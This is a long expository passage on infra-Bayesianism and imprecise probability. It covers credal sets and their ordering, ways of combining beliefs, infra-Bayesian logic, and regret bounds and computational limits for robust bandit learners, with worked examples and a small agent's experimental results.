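An agent with a prior over several infradistributions combines them by weighting them. She can also combine infradistributions without weights, for instance by requiring two of them to hold at once. To compare the results, we need to rank infradistributions by how definite they are.

### The order by information

One credal set is *more informative* than another if the other contains it. The whole simplex is at the bottom of this order because it excludes no distribution. Sets containing a single distribution are at the top and leave no ambiguity. Many pairs are unranked because neither set contains the other, such as two credal sets for a coin that give heads a probability in [0.2, 0.5] and in [0.4, 0.8].

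Lower expectations give the same order. A more informative set gives every gamble at least as high a lower expectation, because the minimum over a subset cannot be lower than the minimum over the whole set. Conversely, if some member of C lies outside C′, then by the separation argument behind the envelope theorem, some gamble has a smaller lower expectation under C than under C′. Infradistributions have a similar order, in which h is above h′ if h(f) ≥ h′(f) for every gamble f.

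The order ranks beliefs by how definite they are, regardless of the evidence for them. Someone who guesses that a coin's probability of heads is exactly 0.37 is at the top. Learning does not always move an agent up the order, because conditioning can widen the agent's probability interval for an event, which is called dilation. But if two agents condition elementwise on the same event, the one who started with the smaller set ends up with a set no larger than the other's.

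### Refinement and approximation

Computer scientists use *domain theory* to describe computations that produce better and better partial answers. *A Domain-Theoretic Foundation for Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets* (Edalat, Di Gianantonio and Farjudian, 2026) applies it to sets of distributions, placing smaller sets, which represent more refined beliefs, higher in the order. An infinite sequence of refinements has a limit, the intersection of all the sets, and compactness ensures that this intersection is not empty.

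Approximation is a stricter relation than containment. A set K *approximates* C (the usual term is "way below") if every sequence of refinements whose limit lies inside C is itself inside K after finitely many steps. For the coin, [0.1, 0.6] approximates [0.2, 0.5], but [0.2, 0.6] does not, because the intervals [0.2 − 1/n, 0.5] shrink to [0.2, 0.5] as n grows and none of them is inside [0.2, 0.6]. Every closed convex set is the intersection of the polytopes that approximate it, so a program can describe it to any desired accuracy with finite lists of vertices. Aryal and colleagues are also interested in finite descriptions, although their lists include the constants of infra-Bayesianism as well.

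Events need some care too. A thermometer of limited precision can confirm that the temperature is above 20 degrees, but if it is exactly 20, no reading will ever confirm that it isn't above. Edalat and colleagues therefore describe an event by two disjoint open sets, O₁ for outcomes definitely in the event and O₂ for outcomes definitely outside it. Other outcomes remain undecided. For a credal set C, the probability of the event lies in

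$$\Big[\min_{p\in C}p(O_1),\ 1-\min_{p\in C}p(O_2)\Big].$$

They show that the map from credal sets to these intervals is *Scott-continuous*, which means that refining the set never widens the interval, and the interval for a limit is the limit of the intervals. A program that approximates C by polytopes containing it therefore gets valid bounds at every stage, and these converge to the bounds for C as the polytopes shrink to C.

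Their other main results are rules for deriving bounds on conditional probabilities, with proofs that the rules are sound and complete. Completeness means that the derivable bounds come arbitrarily close to the endpoints in their formulas. For Bayes' rule, the endpoints are easy to find because the posterior probability rises with the prior and with the probability of the evidence under the hypothesis, and falls with its probability otherwise. In their medical example, a disease has a prevalence between 1% and 5%, and a test is positive for 85% to 95% of people with the disease and 1% to 10% of people without it. After a positive test, the probability of disease lies in

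$$\left[\frac{0.01\times0.85}{0.01\times0.85+0.99\times0.10},\ \frac{0.05\times0.95}{0.05\times0.95+0.95\times0.01}\right]\approx[0.079,\ 0.833].$$

Taking the midpoint of each range would give 0.336.

When the events themselves are vague, a complete set of rules can still give loose bounds. In another of their examples, a sensor measures a quantity spread evenly between 0 and 1. The evidence definitely includes values from 0.6 to 1 and excludes those from 0.1 to 0.6. The hypothesis definitely includes values from 0.8 to 0.85 and excludes those below 0.7 or above 0.95. The formula gives the hypothesis a conditional probability in [0.1, 0.7]. But the probability cannot exceed 0.25/0.4 = 0.625, however we settle the undecided values. It reaches that maximum when the hypothesis covers 0.7 to 0.95 and the evidence covers only 0.6 to 1.

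### Mixture, union and intersection

Suppose that one source puts the coin's probability of heads in [0.2, 0.5] and another puts it in [0.4, 0.8].

| Combination | When it fits | Probability of heads | Lower expectation of a gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal mixture | A fair coin toss decided which source is right | [0.3, 0.65] | The average of the two |
| Convex hull of the union | At least one source is right | [0.2, 0.8] | The smaller of the two |
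| Intersection | Both sources are right | [0.4, 0.5] | At least the larger of the two |

A *mixture* averages one member from each set, using fixed weights. With weight w on the first source, the interval is [0.4 − 0.2w, 0.8 − 0.3w]. The hull of the union contains the mixtures for every w, so it is less informative than any of them. Here the two intervals overlap, so their union is already convex.

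In the order by information, the hull is the most informative credal set that lies below both sources, and the intersection is the least informative one above both. The intersection can guarantee more than either source does alone. Suppose one person knows that at least 30 of the 90 balls in an urn are red, and another knows that at least 30 are black. Each would give "red or black" a lower probability of 1/3, but together their information raises it to 2/3. In general, the lower expectation for the intersection is

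$$\underline E(f)=\sup_{f_1+f_2\le f}\big(\underline E_1(f_1)+\underline E_2(f_2)\big),$$

which is natural extension again. We split the gamble into two parts and use whichever source values each part more highly. The intersection corresponds to pooling all the gambles that either source would accept, and the hull of the union corresponds to keeping only those that both would accept.

Intersecting is also riskier, because the intersection may exclude the truth if one of the sources is wrong, and it is empty if the sources contradict each other. Kosoy and Appel prove that the closed convex hull of the union of two infradistributions, after upper completion, is always an infradistribution, but that the intersection is one only if it still assigns the values 0 and 1 to the constant payoffs 0 and 1.

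### Why the product depends on order

A *product* combines beliefs about two different things, x and y. Kosoy and Appel define the product of h₁ and h₂ by

$$(h_1\times h_2)(f)=h_1\big(x\mapsto h_2(y\mapsto f(x,y))\big).$$

For each x, we find the worst-case value over y, then treat these values as payoffs and apply h₁. So the worst distribution for y may depend on x.

Suppose two coins each have a probability of heads between 1/4 and 3/4. A ticket pays 1/2 if the first coin lands tails, 1 if both coins land heads, and 0 if the first lands heads and the second lands tails.

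1. Put the first coin first. After heads the ticket has a worst-case value of 1/4, and after tails it is worth 1/2. The first coin is worst when heads has probability 3/4, so the product's value is 3/4 · 1/4 + 1/4 · 1/2 = 5/16.
2. Put the second coin first. If it lands heads, the ticket pays 1 or 1/2 depending on the first coin, with a worst case of 5/8. If it lands tails, the ticket pays 0 or 1/2, with a worst case of 1/8. The second coin is worst when heads has probability 1/4, so the value is 1/4 · 5/8 + 3/4 · 1/8 = 1/4.

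The second value is lower because the first coin's bias can now depend on how the second coin landed. In each order, the coin that comes first is epistemically irrelevant to the other, but the reverse need not hold.

Time often determines the order. In that case, Kosoy and Appel use the *semidirect product*, in which the whole belief about y may depend on x. They repeat it to build a belief about a sequence of events. When all the beliefs are credal sets, this produces the rectangular sets that make maximin consistent over time.

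In products of more general infradistributions, an irrelevant factor can also change the value of a gamble. A bet that pays 1/4 if a fair coin lands heads is worth 1/8 under the coin alone, but 3/16 under the product of the coin with the earlier red-and-black example, which values a sure 1/4 at 3/8. Kosoy and Appel prove that ignoring the second factor recovers the original belief about the first if the second factor is C-additive, meaning that it values every constant at that constant.

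Liell-Cock and Staton (2026), in *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely*, address the same dependence on order in a programming language with both ordinary coin flips and flips of unknown bias. They name each source of ambiguity. Flips with the same name share a bias, and flips with different names have biases that do not depend on each other or on how any coin lands. In one example, a fair coin flip determines whether the result is either R or G (heads) or either R or B (tails). A second flip, of unknown bias, then settles the result within each branch. If the unknown flips in the two branches have the same name, the credal set is the line segment from certainty of R to an equal chance of G and B. If the names differ, it is a quadrilateral with two further vertices, one at an equal chance of R and G and the other at an equal chance of R and B. A gamble that pays 10 on G, −10 on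 B and 0 on R has an expected value of 0 in the first case but anything from −5 to 5 in the second.

When two programs share no names, the order in which we combine them makes no difference. Giving the two coins in the ticket example different names fixes their biases before either is tossed, so the ticket is worth 5/16 in both orders. But naming makes exact bounds harder to compute, since k names require checking up to 2ᵏ combinations of extreme biases. Liell-Cock and Staton point out that computing tight bounds is intractable in general.

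### Infra-Bayesian logic

Reading the intersection as "and" and the hull of the union as "or" turns sets of measures into something like propositions. Kosoy sketched a logic on this basis, and *Infra-Bayesian Logic* develops it. The definitions there are:

- A *contribution* is a measure whose total mass is at most 1.
- A *homogeneous ultracontribution* is a non-empty, closed, convex set of contributions that also contains every smaller measure. That is, if θ is in the set and θ′ gives no event more mass than θ does, then θ′ is in it too.
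- If some member has mass 1, the set is a *homogeneous ultradistribution*.

These definitions suit losses and upper expectations. In terms of payoffs between 0 and 1, the loss from f is 1 − f, and the value of a set S is

$$1-\max_{\theta\in S}\theta(1-f)=\min_{\theta\in S}\big(\theta(f)+1-\theta(1)\big),$$

where θ(1) is the total mass of θ. Each contribution therefore acts as an a-measure whose constant makes up for its missing mass. Smaller measures never give a worse case, so including them changes no values. A homogeneous ultradistribution is equivalent to a cohomogeneous infradistribution, the kind whose minimal points have a mass and constant that add up to 1.

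A credal set becomes a set of this kind if we add every measure below one of its members. For a coin, write (s, t) for a measure with mass s on heads and t on tails. The credal set with heads in [0.2, 0.5] becomes the region

$$0\le s\le0.5,\qquad 0\le t\le0.8,\qquad s+t\le1,$$

and the original credal set is the part of its edge where s + t = 1. Not every homogeneous ultracontribution comes from a credal set, since some have no members of mass 1.

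These sets differ from cones because they limit mass. A credal set can be recovered from the cone it generates, but the region above cannot. The region contains small measures on heads alone and on tails alone, whose multiples and sums include every measure on heads and tails, so its cone would show only which outcomes are possible.

A set entails every set that contains it. "True" is the set of all contributions, and "false" contains only the zero measure. Two sources can disagree without their conjunction being "false". Suppose one source puts the probability of heads in [0.2, 0.3] and another puts it in [0.6, 0.8]. Their credal sets don't intersect, but the corresponding sets of contributions share all measures with mass s ≤ 0.3 on heads and t ≤ 0.4 on tails. The largest total mass among these is 0.7, and its shortfall from 1 measures the degree of contradiction.

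"And" and "or" still obey several classical laws. For example, the order of the two propositions doesn't matter, and "A and (A or B)" is equivalent to A. But *Infra-Bayesian Logic* notes that the *distributive law*, which makes "A and (B or C)" equivalent to "(A and B) or (A and C)", fails in general. Let A be the belief that the coin is fair, B that it always lands heads, and C that it always lands tails.

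1. The hull of B and C contains every contribution, because mixing two certainties gives every bias. So "A and (B or C)" is just A, the square where s and t are both at most 1/2.
2. "A and B" contains only measures with s ≤ 1/2 and t = 0, and "A and C" only those with s = 0 and t ≤ 1/2. The hull of their union is the triangle s + t ≤ 1/2.
3. The measure (1/2, 1/2), which is the fair coin itself, is in the square but not in the triangle.

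A fair coin is compatible with "always heads or always tails" here because "or" includes being unsure which of the two is true.

The *modular law*, a weaker version of distributivity, also fails. It requires "C or (B and D)" to be equivalent to "(C or B) and D" whenever C entails D. With B and C as above, let D be the belief that heads has probability at most 1/2. The first expression gives the triangle 2s + t ≤ 1, while the second gives all of D, including the fair coin.

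There is also no classical negation. The negation of A should share nothing with A except falsity, and "A or not A" should be true. Let A again be the belief that the coin is fair. Any set other than "false" contains some small measure on heads alone or on tails alone, and A contains such measures for both. So only "false" is incompatible with A, but "A or false" is A, not "true". An "if–then" that works as it does in intuitionistic logic is also impossible, because it would imply the distributive law, which fails here. Kosoy's propositional version therefore has no negation or implication in its formulas, and states its axioms as entailments from one formula to another.

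The smaller measures do have a practical benefit, because they make "and" continuous when there are finitely many outcomes. The credal sets for a coin with a probability of heads of exactly 0.5 and one with exactly 0.501 share no members, even though the probabilities are close. The corresponding sets of contributions share measures with a mass of up to 0.999. With infinitely many outcomes, continuity fails. For example, the conjunction of "the quantity is certain to be 1/n" and "the quantity is certain to be 0" is "false" for every n. As n grows, the first proposition approaches the second, but the conjunction of the second with itself is not "false".

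This is a serious obstacle to a higher-order logic, which also allows predicates about predicates. *Infra-Bayesian Logic* shows that the homogeneous ultracontributions on a compact space form a compact space, so they can serve as outcomes for further beliefs. But Kosoy's sketch also requires continuous logical operations, and the article tries several other settings without finding one that works. First-order logic on finite sets avoids these problems and is enough for all the article's examples.

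Kosoy wanted the logic partly to measure how complicated a hypothesis is, so that a prior could favour hypotheses with short descriptions. Some descriptions are inconsistent, and checking for this is NP-hard in classical propositional logic. She conjectures that this check takes only polynomial time in a propositional version of the logic restricted to credal sets defined within the simplex by equations alone, as r = 1/3 defines the set for Ellsberg's urn. To support the conjecture, she reduces a related problem about linear subspaces to a linear program, but she has no full proof even for that case.

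## Credal sets as hypotheses about an environment

A prior that favours short descriptions helps a learner only if some short description is true. A learner much smaller than its world cannot expect a complete description of that world to be both true and short enough to use. Infra-Bayesianism therefore uses incomplete descriptions, with credal sets to represent what they leave unspecified.

### Realizability

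The standard guarantees for Bayesian learners depend on *realizability*, the assumption that the true environment is among the learner's hypotheses. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, call such assumptions unrealistic for agents in the physical world. An exact description of that world would need astronomically many states, and the world is computationally far more complex than the agent.

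Other agents make realizability even harder to achieve. Suppose that Alice and Bob play a game repeatedly, and each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to a certain class. Every strategy that does well against the whole class may lie outside it. If Bob then uses such a strategy, Alice's assumption about him is false. Finding a general and natural class that avoids this is called the *grain of truth problem*. Kosoy and Pathak describe it as still open, despite recent progress.

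Suppose somebody refills the urn every day and a Bayesian bettor sees one draw a day. She considers only hypotheses in which the number of black balls is the same every day. In fact the filler alternates between 60 black balls and none. Black comes up in about a third of the draws, so she becomes more and more confident that the urn holds 30 black balls. Anyone who knows the pattern can sell her a ticket on black for 0.30 on each day without black balls, and she will lose the 0.30 every time. We could add the alternating pattern to her hypotheses, but the filler might be using any of countless other patterns.

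### Hypotheses that leave things open

An infra-Bayesian hypothesis M assigns a credal set M(a) to each action a. The hypothesis is true if, after every history and for every action a, the distribution of the next outcome belongs to M(a). That distribution can be a different member of M(a) each time and can depend on the whole history.

For the urn, "red has probability 1/3" is a hypothesis of this kind. It is true whatever pattern the filler uses for the other 60 balls. A bettor who relies on it values a ticket on black at 0, so she won't pay 0.30 for one, even on days when it would win with probability 2/3.

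Kosoy gives a toy example in which a city sets its traffic lights once a day. Two roads lead from a residential neighbourhood, one to the beach and one to the cinema, and a third road crosses both. The expected number of trips on the crossing road is constant, and so is the expected total number of trips to the beach and the cinema. The hypothesis does not specify how this total divides between the two roads, which may depend on the weather, the films or the lights themselves.

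To put numbers on this, suppose that there are 800 leisure trips and 400 crossing trips a day, and that each set of lights has a two-minute cycle. If a leisure road has a red light for s minutes of each cycle, a driver meets it with probability s/2 and then waits s/2 minutes on average, so the expected wait is s²/4. In the worst case, all 800 drivers take the road with the longer red light. The city should therefore give both roads the same s, which makes the total wait

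$$800\cdot\frac{s^2}{4}+2\cdot400\cdot\frac{(2-s)^2}{4}=200\big(s^2+(2-s)^2\big).$$

This is smallest at s = 1, where it equals 400 minutes. The city can find this setting by learning only two numbers, without a theory of how people choose between a swim and a film.

A hypothesis can also assign credal sets to whole policies. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action after each possible history, and the credal set for a policy contains distributions over complete histories. Such a hypothesis can describe environments whose behavior depends on the agent's past actions, as well as those that contain a predictor of its policy. When a task is divided into episodes, Appel and Kosoy treat the policy for an episode as a single action and everything that happens in the episode as its outcome.

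### The robust bandit game

In a *bandit* problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options called *arms*. In a classical stochastic bandit, each arm has a fixed but unknown distribution of rewards. Kosoy's 2024 thesis replaced that distribution with a fixed but unknown credal set. She called the result an *imprecise bandit*, and later papers call it a *robust bandit*.

Before the game, an adversary picks the true hypothesis M\* from a class. The learner knows the class, the reward function r and the number of rounds T, but not M\*. Each round then has four steps:

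1. The learner picks an arm a.
2. The adversary picks a distribution from M\*(a).
3. An outcome x comes up according to that distribution, and the learner sees it.
4. The learner receives the reward r(a, x).

Each arm is in effect a gamble, and under a hypothesis M it has a lower expectation v_M(a). The highest of these is the maximin value of M:

$$v_M(a)=\min_{p\in M(a)}\sum_x p(x)\,r(a,x),\qquad V_M=\max_a v_M(a).$$

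The learner's *regret* is the difference between what an agent who knew M\* could guarantee in T rounds and what the learner can expect to earn:

$$R_T=T\,V_{M^*}-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T}r(a_t,x_t)\Big].$$

If regret grows more slowly than T, the average reward per round eventually reaches V for the true hypothesis or comes arbitrarily close to it.

Suppose that every day the filler puts in exactly 30 balls of one colour, the same colour each day, and divides the other 60 between the remaining two colours as he likes. The bettor doesn't know which colour is fixed. She bets on one colour a day and wins 1 if it comes up. Each of her three hypotheses has a maximin value of 1/3, which she could guarantee by always betting on the fixed colour. If she always bets on another colour, the filler can leave that colour out, and her regret over T days is T/3.

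She can do much better by betting on red until her wins fall behind a third of her bets by some margin B, then switching to black under the same rule, and then to yellow. She falls short by at most about B wins on each colour. The fixed colour wins with probability 1/3 on every bet, whatever the filler does, so she is unlikely to abandon it if B is several standard deviations. For 10,000 rounds, a margin of 200 is more than four standard deviations. Her regret is then at most about 600, or 18 per cent of the 3,333 wins she could have guaranteed. For a million rounds, a margin of 2,000 is enough, and the regret falls to about 1.8 per cent. The margin and the regret both grow roughly as the square root of T.

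### Competing with hindsight

A more familiar standard for learning against an adversary is the best fixed arm in hindsight. This standard measures how much more the learner would have earned by picking that arm in every round, given what the adversary did in each round.

Suppose red is the fixed colour and the filler always makes the other 60 balls black. The bettor who starts with red keeps betting on it and earns about T/3. Her robust regret is about 0, but her hindsight regret is about T/3 because always betting on black would have earned 2T/3.

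Hindsight regret is the more demanding standard, because small hindsight regret implies small robust regret. The best arm under the true hypothesis would have had an expected reward of at least V in every round, whatever the adversary did, and the best fixed arm in hindsight does at least as well. With only three bets, standard algorithms for adversarial bandits achieve hindsight regret of about √T, so the bettor should use one of them.

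With many arms, low hindsight regret can be impossible to achieve. Suppose every number between 0 and 1 is an arm, and one arm, picked at random, always gives a reward of 1 while all the others give 1/2. No learner can expect to find the special arm, so every learner's hindsight regret is about T/2. If the true hypothesis guarantees only 1/2 on each arm, robust regret is 0. Adversarial bandit theory avoids such cases by assuming that rewards depend on the arm in some regular way, for instance linearly. Kosoy instead assumes that the credal set depends regularly on the arm, but allows the adversary's choices within it to be arbitrarily irregular. She acknowledges that the drawback is a weaker notion of regret.

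The problem also appears in reinforcement learning, where actions change the state the agent faces next. Appel and Kosoy cite a family of robust decision problems in which hindsight regret must grow exponentially with episode length. Measuring regret against the maximin value avoids this impossibility result.

### Learning linear hypotheses

Kosoy's main theorem covers hypotheses that impose linear equations on the average outcome, like the equation for the total number of leisure trips. Her algorithm keeps a set of hypotheses that still fit the data and acts on the most optimistic one, the one with the highest maximin value. It plays that hypothesis's best arm repeatedly until the average outcome is precise enough to narrow the set substantially.

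Optimism works here for the same reason as in ordinary bandits. As long as the true hypothesis has not been discarded, the optimistic hypothesis has at least as high a value. If the average outcome fits the optimistic hypothesis, the learner earns at least that value. If it doesn't, the learner can discard that hypothesis and others like it. The adversary may behave as if some stricter law held and never reveal the true one, but this doesn't hurt the learner, because the outcomes it fails to learn about never occur.

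The resulting regret is at most √T, up to logarithmic factors and a coefficient that depends on the problem. The coefficient grows with the square of the dimension of the hypothesis space, and also when the equations describe a line or plane that almost misses the set of possible outcomes. For example, suppose the outcomes form a disc of radius 1 and each hypothesis restricts the average outcome to a line across it. A line 0.99 from the centre has a segment inside the disc that extends 0.14 on either side of its midpoint, while a line 1 from the centre touches the disc at a single point. An error of 0.01 in locating the line can therefore change the worst-case outcome by 0.14, though the same error has little effect near the middle of the disc.

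Regret can also grow as slowly as log T if there is a positive *gap*. This means that whenever an optimistic but false hypothesis leads the learner to a suboptimal arm, the average outcomes the hypothesis allows for that arm are at least some fixed distance from the true ones.

Hypotheses that impose inequalities are much harder to learn. In a limiting case of one of Kosoy's lower bounds, arms are directions in a D-dimensional space, outcomes are points in a ball, and the reward is how far the outcome lies in the chosen direction. Each hypothesis limits how far the average outcome can lie in one direction, and the best arm points the opposite way. If the learner's arm is more than 60 degrees from the best one, the adversary can respond with the worst possible outcome. All the learner finds out is that the best arm isn't within 60 degrees of the arm just played. Expected regret grows at least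 as fast as

$$T^{(D-3)/(D-1)},$$

which is T to the power 0.8 for D = 11 and 0.98 for D = 101. This is a real limit on the approach, because people often know a bound on a quantity and no exact value.

### A more general theory

Appel and Kosoy extend a general theory of decision-making, due to Foster and colleagues, from single distributions to credal sets. The learner keeps a forecast M̄ of what each action will lead to. It then has to choose a probability distribution π over actions that either earns a good reward or produces useful information. One version of the quantity that measures how hard this is, the *decision-estimation coefficient*, is

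$$\min_{\pi}\max_{M}\Big(V_M-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[v_{\bar M}(a)\big]-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[D^2(\bar M(a)\to M(a))\big]\Big).$$

The first two terms compare the value of a hypothesis M with the reward the learner expects from the forecast. The last term is a credit for information, because the data will help distinguish M from the forecast if the two differ noticeably on the actions the learner takes. γ sets the weight of information relative to reward.

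The distance D in the formula is asymmetric:

$$D(C\to C')=\max_{p\in C}\min_{q\in C'}d(p,q),$$

where d is the Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. D is 0 whenever C lies inside C′. Take the forecast that red, black and yellow each have probability 1/3, and the hypothesis that fixes only red. The distance from the forecast to the hypothesis is 0, since data that fit the forecast can never refute the hypothesis. In the other direction the distance is positive.

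Credal sets also make forecasting harder. If every hypothesis gives a single distribution for each action, a forecast close to the true hypothesis can't greatly overestimate rewards, but it can when hypotheses are credal sets. For example, if a bettor's hypothesis fixes only the number of red balls, a forecast of 60 black balls fits it perfectly, even though the urn may contain no black balls. A forecast that averages past outcomes may stay too optimistic indefinitely. Appel and Kosoy instead use an algorithm that imitates a prediction market.

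Their upper and lower bounds on regret do not match, but together they determine which hypothesis classes allow regret to grow as T raised to a power below 1. For linear robust bandits, they reduce the dependence on the dimension of the class from quadratic to linear. For reinforcement learning in episodes with finitely many states and actions, they reduce the growth of regret from T^(2/3) to √T for large T. These results concern how much data a learner needs, and the algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

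### What a learner can compute

In an October 2026 paper, Kosoy and Pathak find a special case of the linear problem in which a learner runs in polynomial time and has regret of about √T, up to logarithmic factors. In this case, the arms and the possible outcomes each form a ball, the reward is linear, and each hypothesis consists of linear equations that connect the arm with the average outcome. These equations must also avoid the near-tangent cases described above.

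A simpler version of the algorithm works in blocks of n rounds. It uses an ellipsoid to record the combinations of arm and average outcome that the adversary has used.

1. If the record contains no possible outcome for some arm, the learner plays that arm. Otherwise it plays the arm with the best worst case over the recorded outcomes. This is optimistic, because the adversary may have worse outcomes in reserve.
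2. After n rounds with the same arm, the learner averages the outcomes.
3. If the average lies outside the ellipsoid, the learner enlarges the ellipsoid to include it.

Each enlargement increases the ellipsoid's volume by at least a constant factor, so there are only about log n of them. A block that leads to one may cost up to about n in regret. In any other block, the average was one that the learner had already allowed for, so only noise counts against it and the cost is about √n. The total is roughly

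$$n\log n+\frac{T}{n}\sqrt n,$$

which is about T^(2/3) when n = T^(2/3). The better algorithm scores arms over all outcomes, with a penalty for those far from the record, and ends a block as soon as the average has strayed too far. That reduces the regret to about √T. (Kosoy and Pathak disclose that they proved the T^(2/3) bound mostly themselves, and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, working from their notes, improved it to √T.)

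No learner can improve on √T regret by more than logarithmic factors. This problem includes stochastic linear bandits, in which the average reward is a fixed linear function of the arm, and earlier work showed that their worst-case regret grows at least as fast as √T.

Small changes to the problem make it intractable:

| Arms | Outcomes | Constraints | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | Ball | Linear | Polynomial time, regret about √T |
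| Simplex | Ball | Linear | The same, using an adversarial bandit algorithm on the corners |
| Ball | Simplex | Linear | NP-hard |
| Polytope with many faces | Ball | Linear | NP-hard |
| Ball | Ball | Effect of the outcome also varies with the arm | NP-hard |

In the NP-hard cases, finding the best arm is hard even for a learner who knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a case in which planning is easy but learning is hard. The third row matters most for credal sets as the earlier sections used them, because the probabilities of finitely many outcomes form a simplex. The urn problem is still easy because it has only a few bets.

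### Experiments with a small agent

In a 2026 workshop paper, Aryal and colleagues present what they describe as the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. It handles problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state.

In the *trap bandit*, one of two arms wins with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. The world is either safe or risky. In a risky world, the better-looking arm also has a small chance of a catastrophic reward of −1000. The infra-Bayesian agent puts ordinary probabilities on which arm is which, but treats whether the world is safe or risky as ambiguous. The table compares it with Bayesian agents that always take the arm with the highest expected reward. Regret here is the shortfall from the best policy for an agent that knows the true world, a stricter standard than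 robust regret.

| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 99% for risky | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for risky | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian, prior of 1% for risky | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The figures are consistent with a run of 100 rounds and a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe per pull. The trapped arm is then worth −9.3 on average and the other arm 0.3, so a regret of 9.6 corresponds to one pull of the trapped arm. The misled Bayesian's median regret corresponds to about 64 such pulls. In safe worlds, a regret of 39.6 corresponds to 99 pulls of the worse arm. The infra-Bayesian agent almost never tries the better arm, so it gets no evidence that the arm is safe.

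I think the comparison makes the infra-Bayesian agent look slightly better than it is. On the same figures, an agent that knows which arm wins more often and gives the risky world probability q values that arm at 0.7 − 10q. This is below 0.3 for any q above 0.04, so a Bayesian only has to suspect the trap mildly to avoid it. The experiment does show that maximin protects an agent whose prior is wrong by a factor of about a hundred, provided someone has included the trap among its hypotheses.

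The *interval bandit* has two arms whose chances of winning may change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always picks the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. The Bayesian agents in the comparison have priors concentrated at corners of the permitted range, and some of these priors favour the first arm. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the range would also pick the second arm. The result therefore shows how much a Bayesian's choice can depend on the prior, but it is not an example of a choice that only an infra-Bayesian would make.

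They also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts money in an opaque box only if it expects the agent not to take a second, transparent box. The opaque box holds either 10 dollars or nothing, and the transparent box holds 1 dollar. Taking only the opaque box is therefore better if the predictor is right more than 55 per cent of the time, and the agent switches to that choice at that threshold. The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so this tests how it decides and involves no learning.

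### What a guarantee is worth when the sets are wide

The hypothesis that anything can happen is true of every environment. Its maximin value is the worst reward that the best arm can give, so low regret under that hypothesis alone means very little. A robust guarantee is therefore more useful when the class contains a narrower true hypothesis.

Several hypotheses can be true at once. If the urn always holds 30 red, 25 black and 35 yellow balls, then "anything can happen", "red has probability 1/3" and the exact composition are all true. For someone who bets on one colour at a time, these hypotheses have maximin values of 0, 1/3 and 35/90 (about 0.39). Appel and Kosoy point out that an agent with low regret on every hypothesis in its class earns, on average, at least about as much as the highest value among the true ones. Adding wide hypotheses to the class doesn't lower this guarantee, so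 the pessimism of maximin applies only to what no true hypothesis in the class specifies.

A learner with no regret can still fail to exploit a pattern that none of its hypotheses captures. Suppose that all 800 leisure drivers in the traffic example go to the beach every day. The city could cut the total wait from 400 minutes to about 267 by keeping the cinema road's light red and shortening the red light on the beach road to 40 seconds. If all its hypotheses leave the split between the roads open, the city can have no regret without ever making this change. If it added hypotheses that fix the expected traffic on each road, it would have to find the better setting to have no regret, but a larger class of hypotheses also takes longer to learn.

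Kosoy regards the adversary mainly as a metaphor for whatever is hard or impossible to model. This reading makes a wide set easier to defend as a description. It also means the agent may give up reward to protect itself against an opponent who doesn't exist, as the infra-Bayesian agent did in the safe worlds of the trap bandit.

The bandit guarantees are also limited to settings where the learner can recover from any mistake, because every round offers the same arms. Narrower sets would not remove this limit. An agent that can break something permanently while exploring needs a different kind of assurance.

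### Why put a prior on sets?

A prior over hypotheses that each contain ambiguity can look inconsistent, because an agent with no grounds for assigning probabilities to the members of a set may seem to have none for assigning them to the sets themselves.

One answer is that the two kinds of uncertainty can have different sources. Suppose there is an ideal prior over complete descriptions of the world that favours simple ones. The agent can't compute with these descriptions, so it replaces each with a manageable hypothesis that keeps some of its features and leaves the rest open. The probabilities carry over to the hypotheses, and the ambiguity comes from the features left open. For the urn, the agent might reduce a detailed theory about the habits of whoever filled it to "red has probability 1/3" and give this hypothesis the theory's prior probability. This account is coherent, but it assumes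 that the ideal prior was reasonable.

The weights can also be useful without being degrees of belief. Worst-case regret under a hypothesis is never negative, since no policy can guarantee more than the maximin value. So if the weighted average of these regrets is at most 5, a hypothesis with weight 0.01 has a regret of at most 500. The weights therefore determine which hypotheses the agent must learn quickly and which it can learn more slowly. Complicated hypotheses usually take longer to learn, so it makes sense to give them less weight.

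The agent could instead treat the choice of hypothesis as ambiguous too and take the worst case over all hypotheses, but this can remove any reason to learn. Suppose that one of two arms always gives reward 1 and the other always gives 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which. A maximin agent tries one arm and then keeps to the better one, which gives a total reward of at least T − 1. Now add a third hypothesis, under which both arms always give 0. Every policy then has a worst-case reward of 0, so the agent has no reason to use what it observes. A prior that puts any positive weight on each of the first two hypotheses still gives it a reason to find the better arm. Measuring regret separately for each hypothesis has the same effect without a prior, because an agent that ignores its observations has no regret under the third hypothesis but large regret under at least one of the others.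 The theorems above measure regret this way, so they don't depend on a prior over sets.
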